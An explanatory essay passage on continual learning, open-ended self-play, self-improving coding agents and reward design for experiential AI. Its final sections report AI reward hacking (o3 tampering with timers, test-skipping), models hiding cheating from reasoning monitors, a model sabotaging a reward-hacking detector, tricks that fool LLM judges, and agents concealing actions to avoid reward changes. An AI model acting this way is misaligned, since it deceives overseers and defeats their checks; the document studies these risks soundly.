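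Earlier results fit these predictions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1-billion-weight model from different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it did over 2% worse on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

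For a model with a trillion weights, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, which is more than the estimated stock of public text. If that estimate holds, plasticity will hardly limit the largest models. But it extrapolates to a model 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and nobody knows what causes the loss of plasticity. Dead or nearly inactive units made up 95% of one layer in a medium-sized model, yet their number stopped rising in a small model that was losing plasticity faster. Sudden changes of task aren't necessary either, since three of the smaller models lost plasticity when they read all eight languages mixed together.

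Imitation can cause a similar problem much sooner. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics solutions and then trained it with RL. A version trained on the solutions 32 times started with a slightly higher score than one trained on them twice, but it improved much less. Its predictions of each next token had become so certain that it tried few alternatives during RL. The researchers repaired it by averaging its weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for the excess certainty. Sutton is therefore right that imitation can interfere with learning from experience, but here the cause was too much repetition, and the damage was reversible.

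### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

RL seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights new tasks, including mathematics, using tools and picking up a can with a simulated robot arm. Some models learned through RL and others through supervised fine-tuning. When the two kinds of model did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept far more of their old abilities.

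Shenfeld and colleagues think this is because an RL model learns from its own answers. They illustrate it with a small network that must answer an even digit with any even digit, and an odd digit with any odd digit. Suppose it sees a 2 and tends to answer 4. RL rewards that answer, so the network keeps giving it. A supervised example that labels the 2 as 8 trains the network to change an answer that was already correct, and the change can damage something else it has learned.

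They measured how far a model had moved with the KL divergence, which is the average of

log(old probability ÷ new probability)

over answers the old model would give to questions from the new task. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the language models forgot. It also led to a way for imitation to win. In the digit experiment, supervised labels chosen to change the network as little as possible caused even less forgetting than RL did. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise concluded from tests on Llama and Qwen models that training on the model's own output is what protects its knowledge, and that slightly out-of-date output works too.

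Later results complicate this. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model forgot less even though its KL divergence was larger. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that imitation causes less forgetting when the teacher resembles the student. A Qwen model that had imitated a larger Qwen model beat the RL models on a science test outside their training, while a Gemma model with the same teacher forgot much more.

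Facts are a harder case than skills, because a model can't discover a new fact by practising. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. When they trained the model on one repeated statement of each fact, it could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen after learning all twenty. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it could answer 46%. Training on its own output gave 31% at best, so that method isn't always the best way to preserve earlier facts.

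How well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the rise in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to use knowledge that is still in the weights.

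### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton told Sequoia in 2026 that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with learned step sizes and a steady supply of new random units. Oak Lab has still to combine the two, so for now this is a prediction. The published remedies for either problem have been tested on this scale:

| Remedy | Largest network | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
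| Continual backpropagation | 18-layer image network | 5,000 tasks, on a smaller network | Kept plasticity, but doesn't address forgetting |
| Stream-X | Small networks for games and robots | 200 million frames per Atari game | Learned without a buffer; forgetting not measured separately |
| Varied examples | 4 billion weights | 20 facts | Kept 46% of earlier knowledge |
| On-policy replay | 8 billion weights | One series of benchmark tasks | Removed most forgetting |
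| Further pretraining on newer web pages | 8 billion weights | Up to 40 billion tokens | Little or no loss on average |

The best results on large models come from methods other than Sutton's. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes some of the model's own answers to old tasks into its training on new ones. In the worst case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. With replay making up 10% of the data, the drop was 0.65 points. However, replay needs stored examples, and the number of these grows as an agent learns more tasks.

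*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of six models on web pages collected after their original training ended. Five of the six also got better at questions about earlier events. Most of the web addresses had appeared in older collections, so the new data included much old material and acted as a kind of replay. Some forgetting also doesn't show up in the averages. The model that improved most on true-or-false questions about earlier events went from wrong to right on 26% of them, but from right to wrong on 9.3%.

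Without replay, even a few updates can make a network forget much of what it has learned. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a model that confines its updates to a limited space within its weights. After four tasks, it had kept 31% of what it could recall from the first. The researchers estimate that twelve updates would use up 90% of the space. An agent that is supposed to learn for years would also have to learn far more than four tasks or twenty facts.

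No method can prevent all forgetting if the agent has a fixed size and the stream of experience never ends. *Nested Learning* (2025) calls forgetting a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. Sutton's big world hypothesis implies the same thing. At best, a method can make the agent forget only what is least useful to it. *Nested Learning* proposes a network called Hope, in which some parts of the memory change quickly and others slowly, much as weights with learned step sizes would.

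Javed believes a network has to learn how to learn while it learns about the world, so he thinks developers must use Oak Lab's methods from the start of training. He told Sequoia that many researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018, but only for sets of problems they had chosen in advance, whereas Oak Lab wants a network to acquire this ability from a single stream of experience. Dohare and colleagues make the same criticism of the older work, since nobody can give an agent samples beforehand of everything it will meet in a changing world.

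On-policy replay and the repair by Liu and colleagues both worked on models that had already been through ordinary training, so developers can reduce forgetting and restore some plasticity without starting again. But these fixes helped with only a few more tasks or one more stage of training, and Javed wants learning that never ends. Developers may be able to test his view without training a new model from scratch. They could continue pretraining an existing model, as Öncel and colleagues did, and learn only the step sizes at first. If the model then forgot less, they could keep the knowledge it had gained from text.

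## Can an agent find its own problems to learn from?

Even a network that never lost its ability to learn would stop improving if it ran out of useful problems. A language model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails. It needs problems it solves only some of the time, and which problems those are changes as it improves. In Go and chess, self-play supplies them automatically because the opponent is always as good as the agent. Most other tasks have no opponent, and a theorem doesn't get harder when the prover gets better. People can write more problems, but those are also a kind of human data.

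An agent working in the real world would constantly meet new problems, but most would be either routine or far too hard. It would still have to choose which ones to practise, or invent easier ones that lead up to the hard ones.

### New, but still learnable

Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and worth learning from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues turned this into a definition with two tests in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). An observer watches a system's products, such as game strategies or practice problems, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. L(t, T) is the observer's expected loss in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products.

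novelty: for any t and any T after t, some later T′ has L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

learnability: for any t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

If the observer stops learning at some point, there must always be a later product that is harder to predict, but each product must also become easier to predict as the observer learns more of the history.

A television that shows random dots, each black or white with equal chance, fails the novelty test, because an observer soon learns the odds and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching it to a new channel with a different, arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch is a surprise, but having seen a hundred channels doesn't help the observer predict the next, so the television fails the learnability test. A mathematics course with twelve levels passes both tests at first, because each level is new and the earlier ones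 help the pupil learn it. Once the pupil has mastered level twelve and the exercises start to repeat, the course is no longer novel.

AlphaGo passed both tests with human players as the observers. Its moves surprised professionals, who improved by studying them, and further training still produced strategies that beat those players. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, because an observer who had learned the whole dataset would find nothing new in the model's output. They accepted that a model could become open-ended if it recombined ideas and something outside the model checked the results.

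### Rewards for curiosity

One way to make an agent look for new things is to reward it for surprise. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) dates his work on artificial curiosity to 1990. In the simplest version, the agent's reward is the error in its world model's latest prediction. The agent therefore goes where its model predicts poorly and moves on once the model improves there.

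Random noise defeats this method, because the prediction error never falls. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent change the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

An agent can avoid this trap if its reward is the improvement in its predictions. Suppose that practising with a door handle cuts its prediction error from 0.8 to 0.6, while an hour of television leaves the error at 0.9. The door handle earns a reward of 0.2 and the television earns nothing, although the television is more surprising. Burda and colleagues also tried having the agent predict the output of a fixed random network that takes the screen as input. The network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the agent can learn to predict it. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent averaged about 8,000 points, well above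 the human score.

Curiosity helps an agent find what is already in its environment. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has a limited number of rooms, so an agent that has explored them all needs a new game to keep exploring.

### Problems that grow with the learner

POET, which Rui Wang, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues introduced in 2019, creates new environments as it goes. It trains a group of two-legged simulated walkers, each paired with its own obstacle course:

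1. POET makes small random changes to some of the courses, such as a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. Each walker practises on its own course.
3. From time to time POET tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

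The exchanges matter because a walker can learn a useful skill on an unlikely course. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on one knee. A copy that moved to a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. After returning to the flat ground, the copy soon walked better than the original. POET's walkers eventually crossed courses that other walkers could not cross when trained on those courses directly. But a course can contain only the kinds of obstacle that the researchers programmed, so Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its walkers can handle every possible terrain.

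DeepMind built a much larger space of problems, XLand, in which agents play games such as hide-and-seek and find-the-object in computer-generated 3D worlds. Its second version has 25 billion possible tasks. An agent called AdA practised there on whichever tasks it could learn most from at the time. After training, it could work out an unfamiliar task in a few attempts without any change to its weights. Language models do something similar in context, but AdA learned to do it by reinforcement learning, without text. Its progress began to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and more tasks each helped, so the network and the set of tasks had both been too small.

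### What language models add

If a program can generate endless tasks, most of them will be pointless. An agent in a simulated kitchen could practise putting two spoons on the table, then three, then four. Each task is new and learnable, so a reward for learning progress doesn't rule them out. OMNI, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to predict which tasks a person would find interesting, given those the agent can already do. The model's training on human text helps it filter out trivial variations such as adding a fourth spoon. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses a language model to write the code for new environments and their rewards.

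Voyager, also from 2023, plays Minecraft using GPT-4, which proposes the next goal, writes a program to achieve it, and corrects the program when the game returns an error. Voyager stores working programs in a library and can call them from later ones, much as one of OaK's options can build on another. GPT-4's weights never change. Voyager collected over three times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. It also had a large advantage over Dreamer, because GPT-4 had been trained on text about Minecraft, including what a pickaxe is for.

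DeepMind's Genie models generate the environment itself. The first, in 2024, learned from internet videos of platform games and could turn a single picture into a playable scene. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a 3D world from a written description as someone moves through it, and the world stays consistent for a few minutes. This gives an agent far more variety than XLand. But the model learned from recordings how the world should respond, so an agent could learn a trick that works only because the model has the physics wrong.

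### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let a language model set its own exercises and used Python to check them. One model plays two roles, proposer and solver:

1. The proposer sees a few of its past tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it finishes without errors, avoids unsafe packages and gives the same output both times, the task joins the pool.
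3. The solver gets part of the task and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program doubles the numbers in a list and reverses their order, so that [1, 2, 3] gives [6, 4, 2]. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives this output, or reconstruct the program from examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

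reward = 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

If the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. The proposer earns about 0.5 on average for a task the solver gets right half the time, and only 0.07 for one it gets right 1% of the time. The proposer therefore earns the most by setting tasks that are hard but possible, and has to make them harder as the solver improves.

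Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training a 7-billion-weight coding model this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best similar model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. A model with 3 billion weights gained less and seemed to level off within 200 training steps, while those with 7 and 14 billion were still improving.

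"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning, since the model had already learned Python from text. Most of the results come from Qwen2.5 models, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards. A Llama model gained 3.2 points from the zero-data method, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written mathematics problems.

Several systems have extended the idea. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero sets mathematics questions, Agent0 adds tool use, and SPICE bases its questions on documents. DiagEvo records a model's recurring mistakes and writes new questions about them.

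Runs like these often collapse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of which problems enter the pool matters most. They trained models to predict the output of programs, starting from 14% accuracy. When they used Python to admit only programs that ran and gave consistent output, accuracy reached 67% to 71%. This worked even when the solver's reward was just how many of its 16 answers agreed. Without that filter, accuracy fell below 1% with every reward they tried. The solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When Python checked the answers instead, the pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was no right answer to learn.

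### Why the problems get worse

Problems can become uninteresting even when the filter works. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than usual, on 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem the model hadn't proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one for it to practise on. AlphaProof also practised on variants of a hard problem, but here the problem writer was learning too.

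When rewarded only for difficulty, the writer learned to make problems hard simply by making their statements convoluted. By the end of the run, over 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined several claims with "or". These theorems were difficult, but the solver learned little from them about the original theorems.

Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model as a guide, which scored each problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty, so a hard problem that was irrelevant or unclear received little reward. With the guide, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the highest level they estimated ordinary reinforcement learning could ever reach. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each.

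The guide's standards for judging problems came partly from the researchers, who read problems from a trial run and specified which faults it should penalize. The target theorems also came from human mathematics. But Lean checked whether each proof was correct.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve divides the work in a similar way, but people choose the problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves a program by repeated trial:

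1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Gemini models suggest changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it, and the good ones go into a database for later prompts.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to change programs instead of the objects they produce. Suppose the aim is to draw as many links as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. Adding and removing links one by one often ends in a messy arrangement that no single change can improve. The best arrangement is highly regular, so a short program can describe it, and a search through programs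 is more likely to find it. For harder problems, AlphaEvolve writes programs that themselves search, each with a time limit such as 100 seconds. One compute-heavy call to a language model can then lead to millions of trials that each use little compute.

Of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It also sped up part of Gemini's training, which cut total training time by 1%.

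Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that expert advice nearly always improved the results a great deal. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property. Without help, it never came close to the smallest known set. When the researchers told it that a set of that size existed, but not how to build one, it soon found sets nearly as small and eventually matched the record.

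Its successors change different parts of the loop. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) replaced the database with a single best program and broke ten records for packing circles, for $28. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the language model runs the search, deciding what to try next. Periodically clearing its context helps it find new ideas, so a long record of its attempts seems to narrow what it tries. AlphaEvolve doesn't change the language model's weights, whereas TTT-Discover trains them on the problem it is trying to solve, according to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026).

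### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and the code that tells the model how to work. Only that code changes:

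1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200.
4. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

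Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had learned to change single lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model they weren't designed for, which scored 19% with the original agent and 59.5% with the improved one.

In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes and progress soon tapered off, so agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. In another, the system kept only the latest agent, and one bad change held back everything after it. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that were worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

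An agent that improves at coding also gets better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a coding task, but improving at poetry wouldn't have the same effect. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system also edit the procedure that proposes changes. The system created a memory for past results and a way to track performance. After it practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, its improvement procedure also helped produce better agents for grading mathematics. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

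### Taste from people, tests from the world

In all three systems, a language model suggests what to try, and something outside the model determines whether it works. The suggestions depend heavily on human data. AlphaEvolve makes sensible changes to programs because Gemini was trained on a lot of code, and Bailey and colleagues' guide likewise relies on human data to recognise a clumsy theorem. The experiments also show that both parts are needed, since the problems became useless without the guide and the model learned to agree with itself when Python didn't filter its output.

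This weakens the opposition between text and experience. An agent can use text to decide what to try, so it wastes fewer attempts, and use experience to correct the text when it is wrong. As with AlphaGeometry, Sutton's objection to synthetic data has little force against Absolute Zero, because Python actually runs the programs. The objection applies better to XLand and Genie, where people or their videos determined what the world contains.

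Human taste may still keep a system away from discoveries that people would think unpromising. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at results already within reach, where nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The new construction in OpenAI's Unique Games proof suggests that models trained on text can go further. Sutton would rather have an agent judge a problem by whether solving it helps the agent plan, not by human taste, but OaK can't yet do this in a complicated world.

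### How long do the runs last?

Kenneth Stanley, one of POET's creators, said on SuperDataScience's *SDS 611* that the open-ended algorithms of the time kept going for only a couple of days or weeks. Later runs haven't lasted much longer:

| System | Length of run | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AdA | About a month before levelling off | Size of the network and variety of tasks |
| Absolute Zero, 3 billion weights | Under 200 training steps before levelling off | Apparently the size of the model |
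| Self-play with a guide | 200 rounds, still improving slowly | A fixed set of theorems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds in two weeks | Cost, and a language model that doesn't change |

Researchers stopped some of these runs, so nobody knows how far they could have gone. Pu and colleagues found that even stable self-play plateaus because the proposer runs out of new problems. Zhang and colleagues say that *Hyperagents* doesn't show unlimited or accelerating improvement, since the tasks, the tests and the language model all stayed fixed.

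AlphaEvolve has been productive for longer. A year after its launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed new results in genetics, quantum computing and chip design, and in July 2026 Google made it available to all its cloud customers. But it has stayed productive because people keep giving it new problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

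## Where would the rewards come from, and can they be trusted?

AlphaEvolve depends on people to write a program that scores each attempt. An agent that learned throughout its life would need a score for everything it did, and someone would have to decide what to measure. In 2021 Silver, Sutton and two colleagues at DeepMind argued that this choice may hardly affect how intelligent the agent becomes.

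In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as means of maximising reward. They imagine an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to recognise and handle pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. It earns no points for planning or using language, but both help it collect more pebbles. Silver and colleagues expect many other rewards to produce similar abilities if the environment is rich enough, but they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn.

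TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its supporters assert it repeatedly without specific evidence. The hypothesis is hard to refute because if an agent collected pebbles for years and never learned to talk, a supporter could blame the environment or the learning algorithm.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to combining all of an agent's goals into one number. Suppose one training plan scores 10 for stamina and 0 for strength, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. Any weighted average favours one of the lopsided plans, because the better of them always gets at least 5 and the balanced plan gets 4. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would favour the balanced plan, so a single number can express a preference for balance if someone picks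 the right formula. But an agent that sees only that number can't tell which score has changed, and may have to relearn a lot when its user's priorities change.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns only what an agent becomes able to do, not whether its behavior is desirable. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would confirm the hypothesis even if it quarried a whole coastline to get them.

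### Judging the action or measuring the result

Silver and Sutton describe the rewards used in RLHF as "human prejudgement" and think they stop an agent from discovering anything its raters fail to appreciate. A Go professional rating AlphaGo's moves one by one might have given some of its best moves low scores.

People can still provide grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is measuring a result, whereas a chef who predicts from the recipe that it will be good is prejudging it.

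No single measurement would suit an assistant whose users all want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a scheme with two levels of learning:

1. A neural network receives the user's goal and a record of what has happened. It selects some of the available measurements and combines them into one reward.
2. The agent learns to maximise that reward.
3. From time to time, the user reports how satisfied they are. This feedback trains the reward network to choose and combine measurements better.

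The agent can learn from thousands of automatic measurements, while the reward network needs only a little human feedback. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog reply that supports the general direction, points out that the chapter doesn't explain which observations should count or what happens when two conflict.

### "Improve my fitness"

This is the goal of the health assistant's user, whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a simple one might be

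reward = 0.5 × H + S + 0.5 × T

H is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, S is the number of extra hours of sleep a night, and T is the number of extra steps a day, in thousands. With some invented but plausible figures, exercise is the least rewarding of these four options:

| What happens | H | S | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user exercises regularly | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
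| The user takes sleeping pills | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The user takes beta blockers, which slow the heart | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A paint shaker shakes the step counter | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The paint shaker example comes from Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes works on alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. In his more alarming examples, an agent with enough power could force the user to do cardio training forever, or bribe whoever runs a Spanish exam.

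Suppose the user complains about the paint shaker, and the reward network cuts the weight on steps from 0.5 to 0.05. The shaker now earns 1 and exercise earns 1.6, but the beta blockers still earn 5. A second complaint could correct that. The scheme can work as long as the user notices each trick before it does much harm. An assistant that can only give advice has few tricks available, since the user would have to cooperate.

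User satisfaction can also rise for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the ratings had helped weaken the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Silver and Sutton could reply that a thumbs-up comes too soon to measure a result, and that a user who was no fitter after two months would rate the assistant differently, but that user may not know whether the assistant was to blame.

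### Work that no program can grade

A proof checker avoids most of these problems because it is very hard to fool. AI has improved fastest where such checks exist, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes from a test they helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and graphics processors for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors gave its work overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative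 results as findings.

The agent also had its drafts reviewed by AI tools. In dozens of rounds its own review process never accepted a draft, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The reviews were a usable signal that something was wrong, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Training on such reviews might teach it to respond better, though nobody tried that here. The test covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since.

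METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar gap in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

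Messy work sometimes ends in a result clear enough to reward. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of where it had stored some credentials. No unit test covers that whole job, but the app either appears in the store or doesn't. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a new research direction works.

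Developers have tried to fill the gap with checklists. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers at Scale AI trained a model on questions that each came with a list of criteria, such as whether the answer includes advice to get urgent help for chest pain. A second model checks each criterion. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the answer meets the first and third, the reward is 7 out of 10. On health questions, using the checklist worked better than having the second model give a single overall score.

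A language model that acts as judge is much easier to fool than a proof checker. Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that several judges would accept a lone colon, or a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step", as a correct answer. They noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings. A checklist is also a form of prejudgement, so Silver and Sutton would expect it to limit what the agent can discover.

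### Would feedback make an agent care?

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but he thinks the reward scheme they propose would produce agents that don't care whether their users live or die.

The paint shaker is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Byrnes adds a second problem, goal misgeneralisation. An agent plans with its value function, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. He gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug, although it would feel good, because they don't want to become an addict. An addict may also take naltrexone, which changes what their brain finds rewarding by blocking the effect of opioids. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer would worry about an agent that rewrote its own reward function.

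Developers now handle both problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off if necessary, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents become good enough at planning to anticipate it. If an agent predicts that its reward will be changed after a complaint, it has a reason to prevent the complaint, for example by hiding what it is doing.

Silver and Sutton discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth making them. They expect user feedback to correct the reward long before that, once the agent's behaviour starts to worry people. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for reducing signs of distress could also earn that reward by threatening people or altering them. He thinks every combination of measurements the network could choose would be dangerous, so a clever way of choosing between them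 wouldn't help. Rewarding only the next hour's results might be safer, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes also explains why an agent wouldn't learn kindness just from the people around it. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns what that person wants and what queuing leads to, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Similarly, it could learn exactly what upsets its user and treat this as one more fact to use in its plans. Byrnes thinks most people have inborn drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves. Nobody knows how to write such drives into a reward function, although he is working on it and believes a solution probably exists.

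Byrnes's argument shows that the scheme gives developers no good reason to trust the agent. It is less convincing as a prediction that the agent will be callous. As the drug example shows, a learner doesn't always end up pursuing its reward. An agent that earned reward for years by making people healthier might come to value their health. He accepts that errors of this kind could happen to cancel out, but sees no reason to expect them to.

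### Reward hacking in trained models

Models trained by reinforcement learning already do some of what Byrnes describes. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its reward in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, in which it could see how the scoring worked. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time. So o3 had hacked its reward even though it could recognise that the user didn't want it to.

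Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned in training to make programs quit before the tests could run. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of these hacks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* warns of this danger in Silver and Sutton's scheme, because an agent that can adapt to people's objections can also learn to hide what they object to.

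In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more worrying result. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

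Developers have corrected many individual hacks. When Composer deliberately issued invalid commands, for example, Cursor began counting them as failures. In a comment under his post, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon fix o3's dishonesty in this way, without new ideas. Developers haven't solved the wider problem of agents doing things nobody authorised. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that one of their systems had hacked an outside company during testing. Those incidents may have had causes other than reward hacking.

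Silver and Sutton hope that slow experiments will hold back self-improving AI, but this applies less well to AI research, which is done mostly on computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase probably comes from AI doing research. The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

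### Is it safer to imitate people?

Byrnes thinks a network pretrained on human text behaves like the people who wrote it without needing a reason to, so if a chatbot seems kind, that is some evidence that it will act kindly. An agent trained from scratch on heart rates and step counts has no such connection to human behaviour. In April 2025 he wrote that language models were already behaving a little more callously as RL became a larger part of their training.

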